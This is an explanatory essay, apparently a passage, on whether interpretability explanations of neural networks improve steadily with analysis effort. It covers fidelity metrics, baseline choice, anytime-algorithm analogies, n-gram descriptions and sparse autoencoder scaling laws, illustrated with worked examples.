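# Whether explanations of model behaviour improve gracefully with more analysis effort

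## What graceful improvement would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computations inside them. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so anyone who wants to know that has to work it out from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

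An explanation of model behaviour improves *gracefully* when its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces what the model does, rises steadily and predictably with the effort put into it, without an early ceiling, and when a coarse version stays usable while researchers refine it. For example, one researcher might report that some part of a model responds to French text, while another spends months listing the exact conditions under which that part responds and what happens downstream. For neural networks, the longer study does not necessarily give the better account, and half of it may not give anything useful.

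### What a language model computes

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes each layer as two operations. Attention mixes information across tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Each operation adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so a layer takes a vector h to h′ = h + Attention(h), and then to h′ + MLP(h′). Attention consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned pattern for moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. These change with each input, whereas the model's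 weights stay fixed after training.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

### Running an explanation in place of the model

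Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model answers "Paris". An explanation of this behaviour names the internal parts involved and what each contributes. For example, an attention head might carry the identity of the country forward to the last word, and an MLP in a later layer might turn the country into its capital. Researchers can test the claim about the head by ablation, which means overwriting its activation with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". If the model answers "Rome" after this last replacement, the head was carrying the identity of the country.

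Ablation shows that a part matters, but not whether an explanation correctly describes what the part does. To test the explanation, the analyst writes it as a rule that computes the activation from the input, substitutes the computed value for the real one, and runs the remaining layers. If the loss hardly changes, the rule has captured what the rest of the model uses from that part. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, which defends trying to understand networks completely, lists this kind of substitution among its preferred measures of progress. In practice, researchers often train a second network to produce the replacement, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A common score is loss recovered, the share of the gap in loss between the ablated model and the intact one that the replacement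 closes.

Fidelity is always relative to some set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff point out that researchers usually check stand-ins on clean text only. They replaced a single word with a synonym in prompts to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared the twenty most active features of a sparse autoencoder before and after. The overlap averaged at most 0.37 across layers, where 1 would mean the same twenty features. Part of the difference reflects a real change in the model, since GPT-2 altered its predicted next token for 21% of these mild paraphrases. Even so, someone reading the features could have reached two rather different accounts of nearly the same sentence.

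### What counts as effort

Analysis effort can go into a longer explanation, more computation to find or check it, or more of an analyst's working hours. An explanation can require a lot of one and little of another. Suppose a small network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 99 and returns the last two digits of their sum. One complete description of its behaviour is a table of all 10,000 input pairs with the network's answers. A computer can fill in the table almost instantly without an analyst's help, but the table is 10,000 lines long. Another explanation might be that the network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and reads the answer off the total. That fits in a sentence, but an analyst could spend weeks studying the weights before finding it. If the network took ten numbers instead of two, the sentence would hardly change, but the table would need 10²⁰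 rows, and checking the sentence on every input would take as many runs. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the general point that such brute-force proofs give a tight guarantee but require a lot of computation.

Size has no single measure either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and they warn that these measures may rank the same explanations differently. Under any of them, the network itself can serve as a perfectly faithful explanation of the network, but one that helps nobody. The essay *Dmitry's Koan* describes two silly extremes of precision. The crude one is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of the few words before it, and the precise one is an account of every bit of noise the network picked up in training. A curve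 of fidelity against size can always reach the top if the explanation grows into a copy of the model, so what matters is how high the curve gets while a person can still read the explanation.

How much of an explanation a person can absorb depends on the concepts they already know. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates the effort of describing a model's parts and how they connect, which depends only on the model, from the effort of interpreting those parts, which grows the further they are from concepts the interpreter already has. A short explanation that uses unfamiliar concepts can therefore take longer to absorb than a long one that uses familiar ones.

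Researchers can also make explanations simpler by shifting effort from analysis to training. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* describes a circuit (a subset of a model's parts that researchers claim produces a behaviour) from 2022 that used over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each to explain one simple behaviour, and left out the MLPs. The essay's author and colleagues trained new models to have sparse circuits, and found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often simple enough to understand fully in a day. This reduced both the size of the explanation and the analyst's work, but it required training a model from scratch, and the circuits explain that new model, not one already in use. A plot of explanation size alone would show the improvement but omit the extra training and the change of model.

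### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Computer scientists encountered a clean form of this problem in robot planning in the 1980s. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt. The objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has ample time to analyse an image and sometimes very little. The longer it analyses the image, the likelier it is to classify the object correctly. Dean and Boddy argued that such a robot needs what they named *anytime algorithms*, which a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, which return some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) later surveyed the use of such algorithms where computing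 the best possible answer is infeasible or not worth the money.

An algorithm's *performance profile* plots the value of its answer against computing time. Dean and Boddy defined several classes of profile, two of which cover most of the cases relevant here. In one-shot improvement, the answer has no value until some time τ and a fixed value κ from then on. Under diminishing returns, the value keeps increasing but the slope never gets steeper, so each further minute adds no more than the last. When several problems with diminishing returns compete for time, the best policy is to give the next slice to whichever currently has the steepest slope. One-shot problems have no slopes to compare, and time spent on one is wasted if work stops before τ. Dean and Boddy noted that they are tolerable when the time available varies little and competing demands are unlikely.

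The effort-fidelity curve, which plots fidelity against one stated kind of effort, is the performance profile of an interpretability method. The analogy also reveals a difference between methods that the curve can hide. Some algorithms, called contract algorithms, need to know their time budget before they start and may give nothing useful if stopped early. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling the budget each time and keeping the last finished answer, turns it into an anytime algorithm. The overhead is bounded, since even at the worst moment, just before a run finishes, the last completed run accounts for about a quarter of the total time spent. Several interpretability methods resemble contract algorithms. A researcher typically fixes the number of features in a dictionary before training it, and a larger dictionary requires a new training run, whose features need not include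 the old ones. Fidelity may therefore rise smoothly across the runs even though no single explanation improved.

### Shapes of the curve

The most convenient shape is a steady power law, in which the remaining error falls as c × effort^(−a) for some constants c and a. A researcher who has measured the curve over a modest range can then forecast how much the next tenfold increase in effort will reduce the error. Whether the reduction is worth the effort depends on the exponent. Halving the error takes four times the effort if a is 0.5, but about a thousand times if a is 0.1, which is just as predictable but impractical for most purposes.

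On a plateau, more effort of the same kind brings almost no improvement, and the sensible response is to stop or change the method. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a nearly flat curve. It asked language models to explain their own answers and measured how much the explanations helped another model predict the first model's behaviour. It varied the reasoning effort of two models over four levels, from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a small upward trend and GPT-5.2 showed no relationship. Over a narrow range of effort, however, a plateau and a slow power law can look the same, and it may take measurements across several orders of magnitude to tell whether the error is approaching zero or a fixed remainder.

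Sudden jumps correspond to Dean and Boddy's one-shot profile. They would appear if a mechanism made no sense until the analyst had all its pieces. A low intermediate score would then be no reason to give up, but the analyst couldn't tell how much more work was needed to reach the jump, so it would be hard to justify either funding the project or abandoning it.

Fidelity can also rise and then fall. Dean and Boddy assumed in their basic analysis that more deliberation never makes the answer worse, and a program can usually ensure this by keeping the best answer so far. An analyst can do the same with explanations if the score reliably measures fidelity. But if fidelity falls only on untested inputs, or if the score keeps rising while the explanation gets worse, the analyst will keep a worse explanation.

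### Two requirements

A method improves gracefully if the fidelity of its explanations keeps rising with effort and its early, coarse account survives refinement. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue among researchers, one participant doubted that a neuron that responds to French text is simply a French detector. The participant's reasoning was that a model might have many neurons that look roughly like this one, that they cannot all be doing the same job, and that much of each one's value to the model may lie in the difference between "French" and what it really computes. If closer study shows that the neuron responds to French, and most strongly to certain constructions, the coarse account was incomplete but sound, and work that relied on it still holds. If the neuron turns out to track something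 that merely coincided with French in the test texts, the coarse account was wrong even though it scored well.

That can happen to careful work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount a case in which two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid. The proposed mechanisms contradicted each other, so at least one explanation had to be revised or discarded.

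### Why the shape matters

If partial effort gives partial understanding, a team with a week and a small computing budget can do something useful, and larger budgets allow proportionately, or at least predictably, more. Otherwise, interpretability is worth funding only where somebody can afford to finish. The participants in the 2023 dialogue disagreed about this. One thought that the gist of a mechanism might well be enough. Another wanted something like 99% of a model's performance explained, because small models already predict ordinary text nearly as well as large ones when both are measured against a heavily damaged model. By a rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and so could leave out exactly the abilities that made GPT-4 worrying. The reply was that those abilities are probably concentrated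 in a few crucial places rather than spread as a one per cent gain over everything. If so, a well-aimed partial explanation could still cover them, although an overall percentage would not show whether it had.

Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on its use. Someone who wants to correct a particular error can work from a partial explanation and test whether the correction succeeds. Ruling out hidden deception is harder, because the danger may lie in whatever the explanation omits. A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argued that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires all the detail, because a person would have to show that no structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

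Some sceptics expect that no amount of analysis will produce explanations that are both completely faithful and usable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the position that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until nobody can use them. It replies that people built these networks as closed, deterministic systems, which ought to make them easier to understand. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) supports the sceptics with a proof that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and the paper leaves nearly faithful explanations to future work. Even if complete faithfulness is out of reach, explanations could still improve steadily with effort most of the way towards it.

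Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to work it can validate on today's models, using measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals. That choice is reasonable if partial explanations are useful, even if no one ever fully explains a model.

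## How fidelity is scored, and what a percentage hides

Researchers can compare an explanation with the model at three points: the activation it supplies, the loss when the rest of the model runs on that activation, and the resulting predictions. An explanation can score well at one point and badly at another, so the same method can seem to stall or to keep improving, depending on which score the researcher plots.

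### Activations, losses and predictions

Variance explained compares activations. If h is the real activation, ĥ the one that the explanation supplies, and h̄ the average of h over many texts, then

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect copy scores 1, and an explanation that always supplies the average scores 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to measure how well a single feature can be read back from an activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports the fraction on its own, as a normalised error. The score takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect which parts of the activation the later layers use.

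Loss recovered takes the later layers into account:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − explained loss) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

The explained loss is the model's loss with the explanation substituted in. In the standard version, the baseline is the model with the activation set to zero. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), uses this version.

Two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions. Suppose the intact model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and the model running on the explanation gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average loss is identical, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss even though the two probabilities are swapped.

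A divergence between output distributions would catch this. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the probability under the explanation. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere, and infinite if q is zero for a token where p is not. The variational distance, half the sum of |p − q|, always lies between 0 and 1. If p is 0.9 and 0.1 for two tokens and q is 0.5 for each, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the variational distance is 0.4. But both measures also penalise an explanation for leaving out the model's noise and mistakes, which an analyst may not care to explain.

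SAEs with almost the same activation error can recover very different shares of the loss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It measures activation error as the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, which is closely related to variance explained. At layer 3, a standard SAE had an error of 0.342 and recovered 94.7% of the loss. At layer 5, the last layer, an SAE of a different design had an error of 0.341 and recovered 3.6%. The standard SAE at layer 5 recovered −55%, which means the model predicted text worse with the reconstruction than with a vector of zeros. Mendoza-Smith suggests that the last layer's output is harder to reconstruct without breaking the step that turns it into token probabilities.

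Within one layer and one family of SAEs, the relation between activation error and loss can be much more regular. Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary size and found that both the KL divergence and the added loss closely followed a power law in the activation error. The relation no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. Activation error can therefore be used to estimate loss along a single curve, but applying the same conversion to another layer or method is risky.

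### The choice of baseline

Mendoza-Smith also trained an SAE on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The intact model had a loss of 2.29, zero ablation raised this to 15.98, and the SAE recovered 98.3% of the gap. The gap is 13.69, so the model running on the SAE had a loss of about 2.52. The zero-ablation loss is worse than that of uniform guessing, which would be 11.9 over 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary. Zeroing the activation makes the later layers put high probability on wrong tokens, so even a poor reconstruction can recover a large percentage of the gap.

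Now suppose replacing the activation with its average, instead of with zero, gave a loss of 6.00 (a made-up figure). The same SAE would recover (6.00 − 2.52) / (6.00 − 2.29), or about 94%, of the gap. If the baseline were a separate, much smaller language model with a loss of 2.79, the SAE would recover just over half the gap. With a baseline of 2.50, the score would be negative. The SAE and the model are the same in each case, and the SAE always adds 0.23 to the loss.

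A percentage of loss recovered means little without the baseline, and percentages with different baselines can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues make the same complaint about zero ablation at this point in a model, where even a very poor explanation can get a high score. Reporting the intact, explained and baseline losses along with the percentage would take no extra work and would let a reader recompute it.

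A baseline that is easy to beat also squeezes the differences between good explanations into the last few points of the scale. In a series of SAEs from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), all with the same training budget, the average number of active features fell from 1,924 to 107, but loss recovered only fell from 0.997 to 0.979. A score for how well the features match their written descriptions rose from 0.69 to 0.84, and a score for how cleanly features separate one attribute from another fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Someone reading these SAEs would find them very different, but loss recovered barely reflects this. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, since small gains in that trade-off need not make an SAE more useful.

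### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a score that needs no ablated baseline. They run the model on the explanation, measure the loss, and estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary language model would need to reach that loss. The compute-equivalent score is this amount as a share of the compute used to train the real model.

To calculate it, one needs a scaling law that relates loss to compute. For the Qwen example, take a hypothetical law

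L(C) = 1.69 + 0.60 × C^(−0.15)

where C is compute as a fraction of what the intact model used. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text, which no amount of training removes. At C = 1 the law gives 2.29, the intact loss. To find the compute that gives 2.52, subtract 1.69, which leaves 0.83, and divide by 0.60 to get about 1.39. Then C = 1.39^(−1/0.15), or about 0.11. The SAE that recovered 98.3% of the loss has turned the model into one that somebody could have trained with a ninth of the compute. Gao and colleagues reported a similar contrast for GPT-4, where 98.2% recovered corresponded to 10% of the compute.

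Under the same hypothetical law, other values of loss recovered translate as follows.

| Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss with the explanation | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.66 | 0.04% |
| 95% | 2.97 | 0.6% |
| 98.3% | 2.52 | 11% |
| 99% | 2.43 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 2.30 | 86% |

Most of the interesting differences occur above 98% of loss recovered. Going from 90% to 95% takes an explanation from the performance of one very weak model to that of another, though the gain looks large. The step from 99% to 99.9% covers most of the remaining distance to the real model's performance. A curve that seems to have levelled off in loss recovered may therefore still be climbing steeply when explanations are scored by the strength of the model they match.

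The conversion is only as accurate as the scaling law. If the unpredictable part of the loss were 1.99 instead of 1.69, with the exponent unchanged and the intact loss still 2.29, the same SAE would score about 2%. Fitting the law also requires a family of comparable models, which outside researchers often lack. Even with equal loss, two models can behave differently. A large model damaged by an imperfect explanation may keep abilities that no model trained with 11% of its compute has, or lose some that every such model has.

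### Interpretation at a given precision

Dmitry Vaintrob's *Dmitry's Koan* argues more broadly that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." His crude extreme is the n-gram model. He points out that counts of sequences up to three or four words long account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a state-of-the-art one, yet they predict text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, or even a much smaller transformer. Vaintrob explains that a model's quality follows something closer to a logarithmic scale than the raw loss. In the Qwen example, an n-gram model with a loss of 4.5 would close about 77% of the gap between even guessing and the intact model, but under the hypothetical scaling law it would only match a model trained with about 0.003% of the compute.

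In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often n-gram rules agree with a transformer's most likely next token. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each one. For example, one rule might count which tokens followed "the", then any word, then "dog" in the training text. Nguyen tested a small transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a larger one trained on Wikipedia. He scored the rules in two ways. One was to look at the transformer's prediction and pick the rule that came closest to it. The other was to use a fixed procedure called backoff, which takes the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training text.

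Agreement with the transformer's top prediction (%), by the maximum number of tokens a rule may use:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, closest rule | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| TinyStories, backoff | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia, closest rule | 24.3 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| Wikipedia, backoff | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

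Picking the rule by another measure of closeness raises the best figures to 79% and 68%, the ones in Nguyen's abstract. But the closest rule is chosen after seeing the transformer's prediction, and the number of rules to choose from grows from 2 to 378 across the table. Nguyen notes that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary would reach 100% and be meaningless. As a check, he measured the variational distance between the closest rule and the transformer on TinyStories. It fell from 0.738 to 0.274, so the longer rules do describe the predictions better. He still calls the result a description and not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will apply. The backoff procedure does make predictions in advance, but its curve on Wikipedia is nearly flat after four tokens.

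Even the direction of that curve depends on the score. When the Wikipedia backoff procedure went from three tokens to seven, its agreement with the transformer rose by one percentage point. Over the same range, the largest error in any single token's probability, averaged over predictions, grew from 0.359 to 0.405. The error probably grew because long phrases occur only a few times in the training text, so their counts give overconfident predictions.

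In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined over 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. They found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: a word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. This figure is not comparable to 98% of loss recovered. It concerns only the probability of the word that actually came next, and frequency alone explains much of the variance because common words get much more probability than rare ones.

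More recent work suggests that n-grams are limited more by short context than by their use of simple statistics. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) tests tree-grams, which are hierarchical n-gram models. For contexts of up to about eight tokens, they came close to the lowest loss any predictor could reach with that much context, as estimated from large language models. They also beat transformers of matching size at short contexts, though the deeper transformers did better at longer ones. A large model's advantage over the best short-context predictor must come from its use of earlier text, so a better account of the last eight tokens cannot close the gap.

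### Choosing the precision

*Dmitry's Koan* argues that a crude interpretation is too easy, but also that an interpretation should not have to account for everything that helps the model predict text. Networks can use spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, and each one memorised improves the loss slightly. Counting only what helps on new text would not exclude all of this memorisation, because a quotation from obscure fan fiction may appear in both the training and the test text. A sensible interpretation has to leave such things out, so it must fix a level of precision at which they no longer matter.

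Vaintrob proposes setting that level by comparing models. A model's *natural scale* is the difference between its loss and that of a much better model, which approximates how far the first model is from ideal prediction. If a model has a loss of 2.29 and a much better successor has a loss of 1.99, the first model's natural scale is 0.30. An explanation that adds 0.23 to the loss, like the SAE above, would fall within that scale, but one that adds 1.4 would not. Like the compute-equivalent score, this method measures an explanation against other trained models instead of against a broken one.

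*Natural degradation* is a way of running experiments at a chosen precision. The researcher picks a loss somewhat higher than the model's own, then randomly samples weights that have this loss and are close to the trained ones. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can do this by alternating training steps with small random changes. The noise is meant to remove mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify but contribute little, such as memorised quotations, while leaving general ones intact. The researcher then repeats the interpretability experiment on the degraded model. If a proposed circuit still works there, it probably reflects something general.

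A commenter on the essay objected that this would make sense for understanding the degraded model, but researchers want to understand the original. The commenter also doubted that a network has a single "most general" version, since one candidate might combine very general mechanisms with very specific ones while another has only mechanisms in between. Vaintrob replied that the degraded model serves as a purified sample. A physicist who wants to study hydrogen atoms heats the gas until the molecules break apart, and an interpretability researcher could similarly remove confounding mechanisms by degrading a model as far as possible without losing the effect under study. He added that natural scales are much too fine for most current experiments, which need far rougher degradation.

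The reply works for a researcher who wants to know whether a mechanism is real, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what a deployed model will do. The deployed model still has whatever the noise removed, possibly including rare behaviours that matter. Vaintrob himself says that loss may be a poor measure of precision, partly because fine-tuning changes it unpredictably. There is still a case for stating a precision, even if his way of choosing one fails.

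### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A high score on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to close brackets. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. The trained models handled new arrangements almost perfectly, and got about 75% of predictions right when the nesting went deeper than in training.

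Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one to determine which token to attend to. They kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. In tests with deeper nesting, an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still often succeeded. The simplified vectors seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which were usually enough for familiar sequences.

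Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues forced the head to attend only to its top-scoring token instead of several. This version matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An analyst who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

The same problem appeared in somewhat larger models that the team trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on programming languages the models had never seen, although deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The worst case was a head that helps copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. All these models were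 small, and the team simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a later experiment that points to a possible cause. A small network had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two directions of greatest variance kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. The easy feature took up more of the variance, so an analyst who added directions in order of variance would find it first. On inputs that depend only on the easy feature, two directions would look like a complete explanation, and adding a third and fourth would seem pointless.

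## Widening a dictionary of features

When researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their number of features, the error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve as features are added, but the best fit to that curve levels off well above zero.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of activations from one place in a model. Each activation x is a list of d numbers, and each feature in the dictionary is a direction in the same space. The design that Gao and colleagues used has four steps:

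1. Subtract a learned offset b from x.
2. Multiply the result by an n × d matrix called the encoder. This gives n scores, one for each feature.
3. Keep the k largest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's direction, add up the results, and add b back.

In symbols, z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the average of ‖x − x̂‖².

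The width n is the number of features in the dictionary, and k is the number used to describe each activation. Suppose activations have only two numbers, b is zero, and x = (2, 1). If the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the best reconstruction with one active feature is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32), which leaves a squared error of 0.16, about 3% of the activation's squared length. Adding a feature that points along (2, 1) would remove the error. Allowing two active features would also remove it, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). A wider dictionary gives an analyst more features to learn, and a larger k makes the description of each activation longer.

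Both the number of active features, k, and the total number of features can be made too large. When k approaches the activation dimension, d, reconstruction becomes trivial. With unlimited features, a dictionary could have a separate one for every activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, but Gao and colleagues point out that such a dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

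Other SAEs differ mainly in the third step. Many learn a threshold for each feature and keep every score above it, so the number of active features varies from token to token and k is its average.

The stated width can also exceed the width in use, because some features go dead during training, meaning they stop activating and never recover. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features in 2024, but only 12 million were alive at the end. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, partly by adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

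### A scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted this law to the results, with natural logarithms throughout:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the normalised error, which is 1 minus the variance explained. The part that contains n is the reducible error, and the rest is the floor, which depends on k.

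For k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The power of n is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.1626, the constant in front of it is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.493, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199. The law becomes

L(n, 32) = 1.493 × n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

Widening the dictionary from 2²⁰ features (about 1 million) to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) lowers the reducible error by 36%, from 0.157 to 0.100, but the total error by only 16%, from 0.356 to 0.299. Halving the reducible error requires a dictionary 2^(1/0.1626), or about 71, times as wide. Reaching a total of 0.25 would take about a billion features, and according to the law no width would bring it down to 0.19. Even the figure for 17 million features is a prediction, because Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their largest SAE to convergence.

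The same calculation for other values of k gives the following.

| Active features (k) | Error at 1 million features | Error at 17 million | Floor | Width needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 180× |
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 71× |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 37× |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 23× |

Raising the number of active features per token, k, from 32 to 128 at a width of 1 million reduces the error more than widening the dictionary sixteenfold at k = 32. It also gives the analyst four times as many features to read for each token. The law holds only while k is small compared with d, so it can't be used to work out how many active features would remove the error entirely.

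The curve looks worse when effort is measured in compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65. If compute per token is proportional to n, total compute grows as n^1.65. Going from 1 million to 17 million features then takes about 100 times the compute, and halving the reducible error takes about 1,100 times. These are probably underestimates for very wide dictionaries. As Gao and colleagues note, token budgets can't keep growing more slowly than width, because the training signal for each feature would shrink towards zero.

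They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same k, and that the error falls more slowly with width in larger models.

The largest SAE in the study had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. It reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The result is from 2024 and covers a single layer, 64-token passages, and an SAE that hadn't finished converging, so it's a historical data point rather than a limit on what SAEs can do.

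### Why there should be a floor at all

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues because a large enough SAE could reproduce its input perfectly. Unlike a language model, which has to predict text it hasn't seen, an SAE receives the activation it has to reproduce. They added a constant to represent the floor because the law fitted much worse without it.

Their tentative explanation was that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the less structured ones falls more slowly as width increases. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2's activations. The error on noise fell as n^(−0.04), compared with roughly n^(−0.26) on GPT-2's activations. Halving the error therefore takes 14 times the width at the GPT-2 rate and about 34 million times the width at the noise rate. The error from a component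 that improves this slowly would look constant over any practical range of widths.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the remaining error is predictable, so it is not all noise and may matter. For each SAE they studied from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models, they fitted a single matrix that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation. The matrix accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

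Missing features would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose the model represents legal language along a direction at right angles to everything else, and the dictionary has no feature for it. The SAE then leaves out the part of the activation along that direction, which a fixed matrix can recover exactly. Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, which such a matrix can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if wider SAEs were learning missing features. In middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width grew more than tenfold with the number of active features held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

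This suggests that a wider dictionary can't learn the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error separately. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction, but they're small. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so sparse features can evidently represent some of it.

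The nonlinear error also affects the model's loss, by about as much as its size would suggest. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

They also checked whether the error came from the encoder, which may pick the wrong features or the wrong strengths even when the dictionary is good. They kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to choose the same number of features for each activation. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The limitation seems to lie in the dictionary, or in describing activations as sparse sums.

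One of their findings does support steady improvement. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly, and multiplying the small SAE's errors by a constant predicts the large SAE's errors well. A researcher could therefore train a small SAE and forecast where a large one will still fail. The finding also implies that widening an SAE lowers the error fairly evenly across tokens, so the difficult tokens remain difficult.

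### Features that come in curved families

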